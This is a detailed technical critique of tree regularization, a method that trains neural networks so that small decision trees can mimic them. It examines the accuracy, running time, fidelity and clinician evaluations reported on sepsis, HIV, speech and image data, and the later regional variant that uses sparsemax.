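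An estimator can predict path length accurately and still make a poor penalty, because training uses only its gradient, which may not point toward changes that shorten the path. That gradient can't usefully be checked against the true one, which is zero almost everywhere. A direct test is to take a step down the estimator's gradient, grow a new tree and see whether the path became shorter.

The sepsis results give indirect evidence that the penalty usually pushes the weights in a direction that shortens the path. Wu and colleagues trained the 41,400-weight network at ten penalty strengths, and the path length fell at every increase. The falls at the highest strengths are weak evidence, since a penalty that ruins the network also shortens its tree. But at λ = 70 the path length, summed over the five outcomes, was 61 instead of 94, and the AUC for death in hospital was 0.736 instead of 0.733.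 A penalty that pushed the weights in arbitrary directions would be unlikely to shorten the path that much without lowering the AUC.

### A parabola in two dimensions

A network with only two inputs makes the effect of the penalty visible, because its predictions can be drawn as a map. Wu and colleagues scattered 500 points evenly over a square with sides of length 1 and labelled a point positive if it lay above the curve

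$$y = 5(x - 0.5)^2 + 0.4$$

They then flipped 10% of the labels in a band around the curve, which gave the network noise to fit, and held out 30% of the points for testing. The network had layers of 100, 100 and 10 units, or about 11,400 weights for 350 training points. They made it this large so that it would overfit without a penalty.

The experiment compared the boundaries between positive and negative areas in networks trained with L1, L2 and tree penalties at many strengths. The L1 boundaries had sharper corners and the L2 boundaries were rounder. As either penalty grew, the boundary flattened toward a straight line and the predictions became poor. Under a strong tree penalty, the boundary turned into horizontal and vertical segments but still roughly followed the true curve. Among networks with an average path length between 0 and 5, the tree-penalized ones had the highest AUC.

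The steps come from the decision tree's tests, each of which splits the square along a horizontal or vertical line. If a boundary made of a few such lines fits the data as well as a smooth curve, it has a shorter path and so a lower total loss.

The parabola suits such a boundary. The positive area is a bowl that covers 28% of the square. A tree with three tests can approximate it with a box where y is above 0.49 and x is between 0.24 and 0.76. The box matches the true labels on 93% of the square. If the tree tests y first, the average path length is 1.9. The best horizontal line matches on only 78%, little better than the 72% from labeling every point negative. L1 and L2 shrink the weights without regard to where the boundary runs, so they don't favor the box over a slanted line.

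The comparison favours the tree penalty because it measures simplicity by average path length, which the tree penalty targets directly and the other two do not, and because a box fits the true boundary well. If the true boundary were a diagonal line, a strong L2 penalty could leave a network with almost exactly that line, while the tree penalty would push it toward a staircase that fits the data worse. The demonstration shows that the estimator can steer a network toward tree-like boundaries, but not that such boundaries are better in general.

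### Running time

Wu and colleagues state that tree regularization takes less than twice as long as L2. Their own timings support this for two of the three datasets. All are for GRUs with a memory of 10 numbers on one ordinary processor, and the times with the penalty include refitting the estimator:

| Data | Seconds per epoch, no tree penalty | Seconds per epoch, tree penalty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
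| Artificial sequences | 30 | 44 | 1.4 |
| Speech | 2,117 | 3,977 | 1.9 |
| Sepsis | 822 | 2,015 | 2.5 |

The claim is based on the speech times. The journal version repeats it beside a table that includes the sepsis times. The speech times also vary a lot, with standard deviations of 439 seconds without the penalty and 812 seconds with it, so even the ratio between them could be above two.

Refitting the estimator less often spreads the time it takes over many epochs. On the speech data, the penalty adds 1,860 seconds to an epoch that includes a refit. With one refit every 25 epochs, this averages 74 extra seconds per epoch, which brings the average epoch to the 2,191 seconds that Wu and colleagues report. The same calculation for sepsis gives about 870 seconds per epoch, 6% more than without the penalty. At that rate, 300 epochs of training on sepsis would take about 73 hours, instead of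 168 hours with a refit in every epoch.

These averages are probably too low because they treat all of the extra time as refitting. The program also grows a tree after every step to obtain a new pair, even between refits. The journal version describes the schedule both as a refit every 25 epochs and as a refit every 25 steps. A sepsis epoch has 28 steps, so on the second schedule the program would refit about once per epoch and save almost no time.

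The papers also say that growing a single tree on 1,000 examples with ten features takes 15.3 microseconds, which seems too fast. Sorting ten lists of 1,000 values takes roughly 100,000 comparisons, so that time would require more than six billion comparisons a second. The 6 milliseconds per path length from the 2019 experiments, which includes running the network, is a safer guide.

In the 2019 timings for intensive-care data, averaged over 100 trials, the relative slowdown was larger. An epoch with an L2 penalty took 2.39 seconds. With one estimator, producing 1,000 blended examples and their path lengths took 5.90 seconds, and training the estimator for 100 epochs took another 21.42. With five estimators, these steps took 6.60 and 39.88 seconds. An epoch with a refit therefore takes at least 11 times as long as an L2 epoch with one estimator, and at least 19 times as long with five. Wu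 and colleagues nonetheless describe the regional method as not computationally demanding.

That description depends on how often the program refits the estimators. The regional method needs frequent refits, for instance every 50 steps, because a small change to the network can greatly alter the tree for one region. Wu and colleagues suggest training the estimators in parallel or refitting only a random selection of them each time.

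The group that devised the method made all of these measurements. It has released code for both the original and the regional versions, so independent checks are possible, but the published descriptions are inconsistent on several settings. For the parabola, the main text of the 2017 paper gives 500 points, batches of 100 and a learning rate of 0.001, while its appendix gives 200 points, batches of 32 and a learning rate of 0.01. The symbol J stands for the number of stored pairs in one place and the number of epochs in the moving window in another, so on the sepsis data a value of 100 could mean 100 pairs or about 2,800. Anyone reproducing the results from the text alone has to guess which settings produced them.

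### How far the estimator can scale

The estimator grows with the main network because each of its 25 units connects to every weight in that network. For the sepsis GRU, which has 41,400 weights, the estimator has 1,035,051. For the largest network in the 2017 results, an HIV model with 54,700 weights, it has almost 1.4 million.

The estimator always has at least 25 times as many weights as the main network, although Wu and colleagues expect it to be "a much smaller model" in general. Running it takes little compute, because a training step uses it only once, while the GRU runs for every hour of every patient's stay. But refitting it, with 100 stored pairs and 5,000 passes over them, takes over 100 times as many multiplications as one pass of the sepsis GRU over its training patients. In the published timings, a refit took only about one and a half times as long as an epoch, probably because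 small recurrent networks spend most of their time on overhead instead of multiplication. Overhead matters less in larger networks, so refitting could take relatively longer in them. The timings cover only networks with 10 units, while the main clinical and speech experiments used 75 or 100.

A hundred stored lists of weights can also differ from one another along at most 99 independent directions, while the sepsis network has 41,400. The stored pairs therefore provide no information about how the path length changes along nearly all of them. Blending past lists adds no new directions. Random lists do, but each one requires fitting a tree, and most of them describe networks unlike the one in training. The success on the sepsis data suggests that the directions in which training has recently moved are often sufficient, but this may not hold for a network a thousand times larger.

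Wu and colleagues describe the method as suitable for networks with hundreds of units, which they consider sufficient for many healthcare problems. For a network with 10 million weights, the same design would need an estimator with 250 million weights, and each stored list of the network's weights would hold another 10 million numbers. A smaller estimator could read only the weights of the last few layers, but it would give no gradient for the others. It could instead read a summary of all the weights, but its gradient could then change them only in ways that the summary captures.

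## Tree-regularized recurrent networks for patient records and speech

In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues apply the penalty to GRUs on one artificial task and three real ones. In each task, the network reads a sequence and makes yes/no predictions at every step.

The artificial data consists of 100 sequences of 50 steps, with 14 yes/no inputs at each step. Seven inputs come from a "signal" process that moves among five hidden states, and the other seven are noise from an unrelated process. The correct answer at a step is yes if the signal process is in its first state and the first input is on. The network has to infer the state from the inputs.

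The sepsis data covers 11,786 intensive-care patients and five outcomes: death in hospital, death within 90 days, mechanical ventilation, and the median and maximum doses of vasopressors. All three published versions of the experiment list a test-set size of 294, which is probably a misprint. If it is correct, a difference of 0.02 in AUC between two models would mean almost nothing.

The HIV dataset covers 53,236 patients from a European database in steps of four to six months. Each step has 40 inputs, including blood counts and viral load (the amount of virus in the blood), and 15 outcomes. Wu and colleagues tabulate four of the outcomes: poor adherence to medication, death, a dangerously low count of CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV attacks), and successful therapy.

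The speech experiment used TIMIT, a collection of recordings in which 630 Americans each read ten sentences. The network receives 26 numbers per step, which summarize the frequencies in the sound and how they are changing. It predicts whether the speaker is producing a stop, a consonant such as "b" or "g" made by briefly blocking the flow of air. A recording has 614 steps on average.

### The network has a memory and the mimic tree does not

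A GRU's memory is a list of numbers, h, which it updates at every step from the new inputs x:

$$z_t = \sigma(V^z x_t + U^z h_{t-1}), \qquad r_t = \sigma(V^r x_t + U^r h_{t-1})$$

$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh\big(V^h x_t + U^h (r_t \odot h_{t-1})\big)$$

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

The V's and U's are weights, σ squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The network computes candidate contents for its memory, h̃. The reset gate r controls how much of the old memory goes into the candidate, and the update gate z controls how much of the candidate replaces the old memory. If an entry of the memory is 0.8, the candidate is 0.2 and z is 0.1, the new entry is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The network then converts a weighted sum of the memory into a probability, which is its prediction.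 A sepsis prediction can therefore depend on whether a patient's blood pressure has been falling for six hours.

The mimic tree has no access to the network's memory. Wu and colleagues train it on the inputs and the network's outputs, and the example counts in their trees show that each time step is a separate example. The counts total 5,000 on the artificial task, which has 100 sequences of 50 steps, and 100,852 on sepsis, or about 14 hourly steps for each of the 7,070 training patients. The tree can therefore use a patient's history only if that history is encoded as an input, such as the number of earlier treatments in the HIV tree.

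If the network often gives patients with identical readings different answers because of their histories, the tree-building program may leave these patients in the same leaf, which lowers fidelity, or it may add tests on readings that happen to correlate with the history, which lengthens the path. The longer path raises the penalty, which probably pushes the network to use its memory less.

On the artificial task at λ = 1,000, the mimic tree predicts yes only if the first and fourth inputs are on and the fifth is off. Wu and colleagues describe this as consistent with the true rule. Given the probabilities they publish, it is the best yes/no rule that uses only the current step. But it misses half of the steps where the correct answer is yes, because the fourth input is off half the time in the first state. About 23% of its yes predictions are also wrong, since the second state can produce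 the same pattern.

A model with memory could avoid some of these mistakes. The sixth input is on only in the fourth state, and the process needs at least three steps to get from there to the first state. So if the sixth input was on two steps ago, the correct answer now is no, whatever the current inputs are. The penalized network's answers match the three tests on all 5,000 steps used to build the tree, so the network made no use of this kind of information on those steps. The penalty may not be the only reason, since the nine-test tree for a network with λ = 1 also matches that network without exception.

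Using memory raises AUC by about 0.03 on this task. Logistic regression and a tree trained on the true labels, which both use only the current step, reach 0.918 and 0.921, while an unpenalized GRU with a memory of 10 numbers reaches 0.950.

One possible remedy is a mimic tree with its own memory. *Decision Trees That Remember* describes a tree that can store a number between steps. In its example task, the tree must report the sign of the first input when a trigger appears many steps later. The tree first tests for the trigger. If there is none and its memory is empty, it stores the input. If the trigger has appeared, it tests whether the stored number is negative. A mimic tree like this could imitate a network that uses history in simple ways, though a person simulating the tree would have to keep track of the stored number as well as the tests.

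### Accuracy cost on the sepsis data

The accuracy cost of tree regularization is the AUC of a comparison model minus the AUC of the penalized network on the same test data. It depends on the comparison, and four are useful:

- **The same network without the penalty** isolates the effect of the penalty.
- **The best-tuned network**, the unpenalized GRU of whatever size scores highest, shows what someone who cared only about accuracy would give up.
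- **A decision tree trained on the true outcomes** shows whether the network is worth having at all, since the tree is the obvious alternative.
- **Logistic regression** shows the same for a plain weighted sum of the current readings.

The appendix to the 2017 paper has the numbers for all four. In the table below, path lengths are summed over all five outcomes, and unit counts are the size of the GRU's memory. The penalized networks all have 100 units.

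| Model | AUC, death in hospital | AUC, ventilation | Total path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.698 | 0.824 | 32 |
| Tree trained on outcomes | 0.702 | 0.851 | 76 |
| GRU, 5 units, no penalty | 0.736 | 0.880 | 45 |
| GRU, 30 units, no penalty | 0.760 | 0.893 | 73 |
| GRU, 100 units, no penalty | 0.733 | 0.878 | 94 |
| λ = 70 | 0.736 | 0.881 | 61 |
| λ = 2,000 | 0.723 | 0.834 | 48 |
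| λ = 5,000 | 0.655 | 0.675 | 26 |
| λ = 8,000 | 0.530 | 0.503 | 13 |

A mild penalty does not reduce accuracy, as the row for λ = 70 shows. At λ = 2,000, the accuracy loss for ventilation is 0.045 relative to the same network, 0.059 relative to the best-tuned one and 0.017 relative to the tree, but the network is still 0.009 ahead of logistic regression. At λ = 5,000, the losses are 0.20, 0.22 and 0.18, and the network is 0.15 behind logistic regression.

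Logistic regression has a total path length of 32. The penalized network has a shorter path at three of the tested penalty strengths, and at all three its AUC is lower than logistic regression's on all five outcomes.

Tree regularization compares even less favourably with small GRUs. A GRU with 5 units and no penalty has a shorter path than the 100-unit network at λ = 2,000, and a higher AUC on every outcome. An unpenalized GRU with 15 units has the same path length as the network at λ = 70 (61.0) and a higher AUC on every outcome, though by only 0.003 to 0.017. So on the sepsis data, making the network smaller works better than penalizing a large one, down to a total path length of about 45. The only GRU in the table with a shorter path than that has a single unit, and its AUC for death in hospital is 0.39, which is worse than guessing.

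Wu and colleagues don't discuss this comparison. The 5-unit GRU still isn't simulatable in Lipton's sense, because a prediction after 15 hours takes almost 10,000 multiplications, but the penalized network needs far more.

Small differences in these results are probably noise. The AUC for death in hospital is 0.712 at λ = 20 and 0.736 at λ = 70, and there is no good reason for a stronger penalty to help that much. Wu and colleagues report one run per setting and no error ranges, so I would not trust gaps below about 0.02. The 0.046 gap between the 5-unit GRU and the penalized network on ventilation is larger.

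### Accuracy cost on the HIV and speech data

Tree regularization does better on HIV. The penalized networks again have 100 units:

| Model | Poor adherence | Death | Low CD4 count | Therapy success | Total path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.688 | 0.703 | 0.574 | 0.609 | 39 |
| Tree trained on outcomes | 0.710 | 0.760 | 0.594 | 0.629 | 62 |
| GRU, 75 units, no penalty | 0.762 | 0.851 | 0.712 | 0.749 | 65 |
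| GRU, 100 units, no penalty | 0.734 | 0.822 | 0.698 | 0.724 | 67 |
| λ = 300 | 0.725 | 0.818 | 0.726 | 0.675 | 54 |
| λ = 2,000 | 0.703 | 0.817 | 0.634 | 0.663 | 50 |
| λ = 5,000 | 0.655 | 0.758 | 0.614 | 0.635 | 24 |
| λ = 8,000 | 0.587 | 0.741 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 7 |

At λ = 5,000, the network performs about as well as the directly trained tree on three of the four outcomes, with a path less than half as long. It also beats logistic regression on those three. In predicting death, the network beats logistic regression even at the strongest penalty. At λ = 5,000, it scores 0.09 to 0.11 lower than the best-tuned GRU on all four outcomes.

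On HIV, the penalty had to be fairly strong before it shortened the path. The path length is 67 without a penalty and 91 at λ = 0.01, and it first drops below 67 at λ = 300. A penalty of 0.01 should hardly affect training, so two nearly identical training runs can evidently differ by 24 tests, which is another reason to distrust fine comparisons.

On speech there is only one outcome, so the path lengths are not sums. The penalized networks have 75 units:

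| Model | AUC | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.775 | 23 |
| Tree trained on outcomes | 0.867 | 59 |
| GRU, 1 unit, no penalty | 0.917 | 43 |
| GRU, 75 units, no penalty | 0.962 | 69 |
| λ = 10 | 0.929 | 47 |
| λ = 500 | 0.900 | 28 |
| λ = 700 | 0.863 | 25 |
| λ = 1,000 | 0.708 | 17 |

The result at λ = 500 is the strongest evidence for the method in these tables. The network has a higher AUC than the directly trained tree and a path half as long, and no unpenalized GRU in the table has a path below 42. Its AUC is 0.062 lower than that of the unpenalized network, which is also the best-tuned one.

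However, the mimic tree at that strength is probably not simulatable. In the journal version, Wu and colleagues write that paths beyond 20 would be extremely hard, if not impossible, for a person to understand, and that a path of 30 on speech "is still not interpretable". The 2017 paper had counted paths of up to 25 as small enough to simulate by hand. Getting below 20 on speech takes λ = 1,000, where the network performs worse than logistic regression. Even short paths would not help much, because most people know as little about the 26 sound measurements as about single pixels.

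### "Without sacrificing predictive power"

According to the abstract of the 2017 paper, tree regularization yields models that are easier to simulate than those trained with L1 or L2 penalties, "without sacrificing predictive power". The abstracts of Wu and colleagues' workshop talk that year and of the journal version contain the same phrase.

The evidence is a set of plots of AUC against path length, one for each outcome, for networks trained with tree, L1 and L2 penalties at many strengths. At equal path lengths, networks trained with the tree penalty have higher AUCs. The gain is 0.05 to 0.1 on sepsis at path lengths of 2 to 10 and on speech at path lengths of 20 to 30. On HIV, it is 0.03 to 0.15 for low CD4 counts at path lengths of 10 to 15, and 0.03 to 0.05 for poor adherence at path lengths of 19 to 25. On the artificial task, networks with the tree penalty reach an AUC of about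 0.9 with a path length of 10, and those with L1 or L2 need a path length of more than 25 to match it. Wu and colleagues also tried a mixture of L1 and L2 and report that it did no better, but they don't show the results.

These gains are plausible, and they support the narrower claim that the tree penalty works better than L1 or L2 if you need a short mimic tree. As on the parabola, this is unsurprising, because only the tree penalty is designed to produce short trees. The appendix tables leave out the L1 and L2 networks, so readers can't check the gains against exact numbers.

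The gains also occur where the penalized network has already lost accuracy. A path length of 2 to 10 for each sepsis outcome adds up to roughly 10 to 50 for all five, and the penalized networks in that range of the table have ventilation AUCs between 0.50 and 0.83, compared with 0.88 without the penalty. Raising the AUC by 0.05 over an L2 network with an equally short tree is a real improvement, but both networks may be less accurate than logistic regression.

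I think the claim "without sacrificing predictive power" is true for mild penalties and for the comparison with L1 and L2 at equal path length. It's false for networks whose mimic trees are short enough for a person to use, at least if we take the published path lengths at face value. Wu and colleagues chose λ = 2,000 for the sepsis trees they showed to a clinician, and at that strength the ventilation AUC is 0.045 lower than without the penalty.

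The mimic trees in the figures are much smaller than the published path lengths suggest, which complicates this judgement. If the figures are right, a person can already follow the sepsis trees at λ = 2,000, and a hospital might well accept the loss in AUC, which is about 0.01 for death in hospital and 0.045 for ventilation. But then the published path lengths of the other models are probably too high as well, including that of the 5-unit GRU, which has better AUCs and no penalty.

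### Fidelity and stability

Wu and colleagues report the fidelity of the mimic trees on test data. On sepsis it is 0.81 for death in hospital, 0.88 for death within 90 days, 0.90 for ventilation, and 0.92 and 0.93 for the median and maximum vasopressor doses. On HIV it ranges from 0.84 for low CD4 counts to 0.93 for death and for the onset of AIDS. It is 0.88 on the artificial task and 0.85 on speech. A clinician who uses the tree for death in hospital would therefore predict the network's output incorrectly for about one hour in five.

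It is unclear which trees the fidelity table describes. The table covers networks with 50 units on the real data and does not give the penalty strength, while the sepsis trees in the figures come from a network with 100 units. Based on the counts in the figures of Wu and colleagues and in the journal version, the other sepsis trees match their network about as often as the vasopressor tree does on the hours used to build them. They match on 97.6% of those hours for death in hospital, 97.9% for death within 90 days and 98.0% for ventilation.

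Trees usually do worse on new data than on the data they were built from, but these trees have at most 14 end points, each with at least 1,000 examples, so overfitting is unlikely to explain a drop from 98% to 81%. The fidelity table probably describes networks with a weaker penalty, in which case the trees a clinician would use may be more faithful than the table indicates.

The HIV tree for poor adherence has the opposite problem. The counts at its end points add up to 73,885 examples, and choosing the more common answer at each end point would match only 63.5% of them. The table gives a fidelity of 0.90 for this outcome. The figure also assigns an answer to each end point, but four of the eight answers contradict the counts, whichever of the two counts stands for poor adherence, so a reader could not simulate the network from this figure.

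Stability matters because a clinician is unlikely to trust an explanation that changes each time someone retrains the network. The evidence for stability is ten runs on the artificial task, seven of which produced identical trees. The main text gives the penalty strength for these runs as 7,000, but the appendix gives 1,000. In two of the other three runs, the tree has the same first three tests and then adds two on noise inputs. The last run produced a tree with a different structure, and its network answered yes on only 99 of the 5,000 steps, compared with 587 for the common tree. The correct answer is yes on about 15% of steps, so that network missed most of them. Wu and colleagues don't report each run's AUC, which would show whether the three other trees come from worse networks.

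With a weaker penalty of 0.01, the ten runs produced large trees that differed widely, so the strong penalty makes the trees more consistent. For sepsis, the paper states that repeated runs gave nearly identical trees, but it shows none of them. Consistency is harder to achieve for sepsis because many of the 35 inputs are correlated, so different trees could fit about equally well.

### What clinicians said about the trees

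Wu and colleagues showed the sepsis trees for death in hospital and for ventilation to a clinician who treats sepsis. He said they helped him understand what the models might be doing and decide whether to trust them. He considered the ventilation tree sensible because it used the concentration of inhaled oxygen, the breathing rate, and blood levels of carbon dioxide and oxygen, all of which measure how well a patient is breathing.

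The tree for death in hospital puzzled him because it predicted death for some young patients with no organ failure and survival for some young patients with organ failure. Wu and colleagues write that this led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data, and that a simple analysis of how sensitive the network is to each input would not have made such reasoning possible.

A simpler explanation is that the figure's labels are swapped. Each point in these trees shows two counts, one for each of the network's answers. In the trees for the artificial task, the first count is labeled "off" and the second "on", but in the sepsis trees the labels are reversed. If the same program drew all the trees, it probably put the counts in the same order, and the sepsis labels are wrong.

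The medical content supports this. The tree as printed predicts death in all 27,606 hours for patients aged 64 or younger with blood urea nitrogen of 28 or lower and a platelet count above 102, whose kidneys and clotting are in fairly good shape. For patients in the same age group with blood urea nitrogen above 50, a sign of failing kidneys, it predicts survival in all 5,385 hours. With the labels swapped, both predictions are what a doctor would expect.

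The ventilation tree has the same problem. As printed, it predicts no ventilation for anyone who scores below 14 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, where 15 is fully alert. It predicts ventilation mainly for alert patients who need little extra oxygen. With the labels swapped, it predicts ventilation for patients with reduced consciousness and for those who need a lot of oxygen. The journal version's later ventilation trees, which print only the counts, also fit the swapped reading.

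Swapping the labels does not make everything consistent, because the network would then predict death in hospital for 65% of patient-hours and death within 90 days for only 6%. The printed figures, 35% and 94%, are also hard to believe. The cutoffs between yes and no may differ from what the paper describes.

If the labels are swapped, the clinician's puzzle came from the figure and not from missing variables. This would still count in favour of simulatable trees, because he found an error by following the tree's branches. But he approved the ventilation tree because of which inputs it used, and that is a much weaker check than simulating it. Nothing in the paper indicates that he noticed its predictions ran in the wrong direction, though working through the tree for one unconscious patient would have shown this.

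Clinical collaborators also supported the HIV tree's choice of inputs, confirming that initial viral load and the number of earlier treatments are useful predictors of poor adherence. Wu and colleagues cite studies showing that the disease progresses faster in patients with a high initial viral load. These patients often have to take several drugs at once, which makes it harder to take them all as prescribed.

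In these conversations, the clinicians did not see trees from unpenalized or L2-penalized networks for comparison, and nobody asked them to predict the network's output for a particular patient.

### A GRU that corrects a hidden Markov model

Wu and colleagues also tested a hybrid of a GRU and a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM assumes that a patient is always in one of a fixed number of unobserved states. Each state has typical values for the measurements and a probability of moving to each of the other states in the next hour. The HMM uses the measurements so far to calculate the probability that the patient is in each state, and predicts from a weighted sum of these probabilities. Wu and colleagues consider HMMs interpretable because a person can examine each state, for example by looking at which patients are in it.

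In the hybrid, a GRU trained together with the HMM corrects the HMM's errors. The tree penalty applies only to the GRU's output, and the path length is that of the GRU's mimic tree alone. A path length of zero means that the GRU never changes a prediction enough to affect the tree, so the predictions come essentially from the HMM.

The 2017 paper reports that on ventilation, the hybrid needs a path length of 28 to reach an AUC of 0.88, while a GRU alone needs 60. These numbers match the appendix totals for all five outcomes, 27.8 for a hybrid and 61.0 for a GRU with λ = 70. The plotted path lengths for ventilation alone are lower, staying below about 13.

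The bigger problem is that the hybrid's path length leaves out the HMM. Wu and colleagues also built mimic trees for HMMs without a GRU. For the sepsis HMM with 50 states, the size used in the hybrid, the total path length is 66. Adding the hybrid's 28 gives 94, the same as for the unpenalized 100-unit GRU. A single tree for the whole hybrid might be shorter than this sum, but there's no reason to expect it to be near 28.

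On the artificial task, the hybrid with the strongest penalty has a path length of 0 and an AUC of 0.93591. The 5-state HMM alone has the same AUC to five decimal places, with a path length of 25.6. On speech, the hybrid with a path length of 0 reaches 0.913, slightly below the 0.919 of the HMM alone, whose path length is 64.

Simulating the HMM by hand is also a lot of work. A 50-state HMM for sepsis has 6,300 numbers, including 2,500 probabilities for moving between states. Updating the state probabilities each hour takes 2,500 multiplications for that table alone, before accounting for the patient's 35 new readings. The HMM may be decomposable, if each state means something to a doctor, but it is not simulatable. Calling the hybrid's ideal path length zero confuses decomposability with simulatability.

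The hybrid is still a reasonable way to improve an HMM that people already want to use. On ventilation, HMMs alone reach an AUC of about 0.81, and the hybrid with a total GRU path length of 28 reaches 0.88. On speech, adding a GRU with a path length of 10 raises the AUC from 0.919 to 0.929. The tree shows roughly how the GRU corrects the HMM, but people have to understand the HMM separately.

Some of the hybrid's HIV results appear to be a copying error. Its AUCs for low CD4 counts at penalty strengths of 0.5, 50, 200, 600 and 1,000 match the sepsis hybrid's ventilation AUCs at the same strengths to four decimal places. They lie between 0.874 and 0.891, whereas the HIV hybrid without a penalty has an AUC of 0.792. It seems best to ignore this column until Wu and colleagues correct it.

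### What the journal version adds

The journal version repeats the sequence experiments with the same numbers and adds plots and mimic trees for two more sepsis outcomes. It also applies the penalty to image classification on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST). The network reads pixels, while the mimic tree receives the average brightness of square patches of several sizes, so that each test in the tree refers to an area of the image that a person can look at.

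Without a penalty, the network was more than 10 percentage points more accurate than a directly trained tree on both collections. With a strong penalty, its accuracy dropped to about that of the tree. In between, at low to medium path lengths, the penalized network did better than both the tree and networks with L1 or L2 penalties, especially on clothing. The L1 and L2 penalties had little effect until they were strong enough to reduce the network to guessing.

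Wu and colleagues took ten random images from each collection and marked the patches that the mimic tree tested. Stronger penalties led to fewer patches, and many lay on prominent curves or on blank areas that distinguish, for example, a 7 from a 9. They judged by eye that the patches were sensible. As with the medical trees, neither version of the paper reports an experiment in which people used a tree to predict the network's answers.

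## Separate small trees for separate groups of inputs

The single mimic tree's predictions of death in hospital differed from the network's in about one case in five. Wu and colleagues note that a hospital could require a fidelity of 0.95 and find that no tree small enough to work through reaches it. A stronger penalty would push the network toward a small tree but make it less accurate.

*Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) introduces regional tree regularization. The method still trains one network, but it divides the inputs into groups, called regions, and grows a separate decision tree to imitate the network on each one. The regions don't overlap, and the researchers fix them before training. Because each tree covers only one region, every tree can be small even if no small tree could imitate the network on all inputs.

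Doctors already divide patients in this way. An intensive-care specialist expects different rules on a surgical ward than on a cardiac ward. Wu and colleagues cite cognitive science research finding that people expect different rules in different contexts. Choosing regions that match these divisions lets designers build medical knowledge into the training.

A single average can also hide what happens to a small group. Suppose 900 patients with mild illness need one test each and 100 with severe illness need six, so the average path length is 1.5. If training makes the network give every severely ill patient the same answer, their tree needs no tests and the average falls to 0.9. The penalty has dropped by 40%, but the predictions are now useless for the severely ill patients, who need them most. Wu and colleagues cite this risk as a reason to treat each region separately.

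### Between one tree for everybody and one explanation per patient

Methods that fit a simple model around one input leave the user unsure how far the explanation extends. A doctor might learn that one patient's predicted risk rises as blood pressure falls, but not whether this also holds for the next patient, whose pressure is five points lower. A regional tree covers a stated group of inputs, such as all patients on the surgical ward.

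Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with points on a plane, where the true decision boundary changes form at x = 0.4. With a penalty based on one tree, the network learned a boundary that was too simple and missed the change. When they made the regions as small as possible, to imitate explanations of single inputs, the rules varied a lot between neighbouring points. With two regions that met at x = 0.4, the network learned a simple boundary on each side. This is the best case for the method, because the regions meet exactly where the true boundary changes.

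### Sum, maximum and sparsemax

With R regions, the program computes R average path lengths, Ω₁ to Ω_R, and has to combine them into one penalty. The simplest choice is to add them up:

$$\lambda \sum_{r=1}^{R} \Omega_r(W)$$

The sum penalizes a test equally in every region, so training removes tests wherever this does least harm to the predictions. Suppose one region needs one test and another needs six, and each test adds 10 units to the loss. Removing the only test in the simple region might raise the prediction error by 8 units, while removing one of the six might raise it by 15. Training then removes the simple region's test, so the network gives everybody there the same answer, and leaves the complex region alone. Wu and colleagues saw this on a plane with one simple and one complex region, where training with the sum reduced one region to a trivial boundary from two different random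 starts.

They describe the sum as equivalent to penalizing a single tree that first sorts inputs by region, which is true only if the regions are equally large. A single tree's average path length weights each region by its number of examples, so a group with 2% of the patients would get 2% of the weight, while in the sum every group has equal weight.

Wu and colleagues instead penalize the longest of the regional path lengths:

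$$\Omega_{\text{regional}}(W) = \max\big(\Omega_1(W), \dots, \Omega_R(W)\big)$$

In the example, the maximum is 6 with or without the simple region's test, so removing that test doesn't lower the penalty. A penalty of more than 15 units per test would shorten the path in the complex region and leave the simple one unchanged. A drawback of the maximum is that the path in the simple region could grow from one test to five without increasing the penalty.

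The papers call this the L0 penalty, although the largest entry is usually called L-infinity, and L0 normally means the number of nonzero entries. They also use "L0" for sparsemax, which they use in practice to approximate the maximum.

Gradient descent works badly with the maximum because each step depends only on the region with the longest path. All regions share one set of weights, so shortening the path in one region can lengthen it in another. That other region then has the longest path, and the next step pushes the weights back. Wu and colleagues found that learning was slow and that training could get stuck alternating between regions.

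Sparsemax gives each region a weight. It subtracts the same amount from every path length and turns negative results into zeros, and it chooses the amount so that the results add up to 1. For path lengths of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3, the amount is 1.25, which leaves 0.75, 0.25 and −0.95, so the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. For 8, 5 and 3, the amount is 7, and the weights are 1, 0 and 0. A more familiar alternative, softmax, also produces weights that add up to 1, but never exactly zero:

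| Path lengths | Maximum | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.5, 0.3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.56, 0.34, 0.10 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| 8, 5, 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.947, 0.047, 0.006 | 1, 0, 0 |

Softmax always gives simple regions some weight, so it keeps pushing them toward a single answer. Wu and colleagues found that softmax, the sum and a sum of squares all reduced regions with simple boundaries to trivial ones. Only sparsemax avoided this, and training with it was also faster and more stable than with the plain maximum.

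Sparsemax differs from the maximum only when the two longest paths are less than one unit apart. With path lengths of 5.1 and 5.0, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45, so both regions affect the next step and the back-and-forth should be milder. With 6 and 5, the weights are 1 and 0, as with the maximum.

The scale of the path lengths therefore strongly affects which regions are penalized. If the program divided 8, 5 and 3 by ten before applying sparsemax, the weights would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the penalty would apply to even the simplest region. Neither the regional paper nor the journal version specifies whether the program rescales the lengths.

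Wu and colleagues also don't spell out how the weights enter the loss. The penalty probably multiplies each region's estimated path length by its weight and adds up the products. When the program computes the gradient, it could treat the weights as constants or account for the fact that they depend on the path lengths. Wu and colleagues mention that formulas for the second approach are available, which suggests that they used it.

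The second approach can slightly favor making the simpler region more complex. Suppose two regions have path lengths of 2.0 and 1.2, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The penalty is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 1.92. If the shorter path grows to 1.3, the weights become 0.85 and 0.15, and the penalty falls to 1.895. With constant weights, the gradient would shorten both paths. Anyone reimplementing the method has to choose between the two approaches.

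The algorithm printed in the regional paper also sorts the path lengths in the wrong order. The standard procedure sorts them from longest to shortest to find the amount to subtract, but the paper sorts them from shortest to longest. For path lengths of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3, the paper's order gives 0.93 as the amount to subtract, and the resulting weights add up to 1.63 instead of 1. This is probably just a misprint, because the weights in the journal version's illustration do add up to 1.

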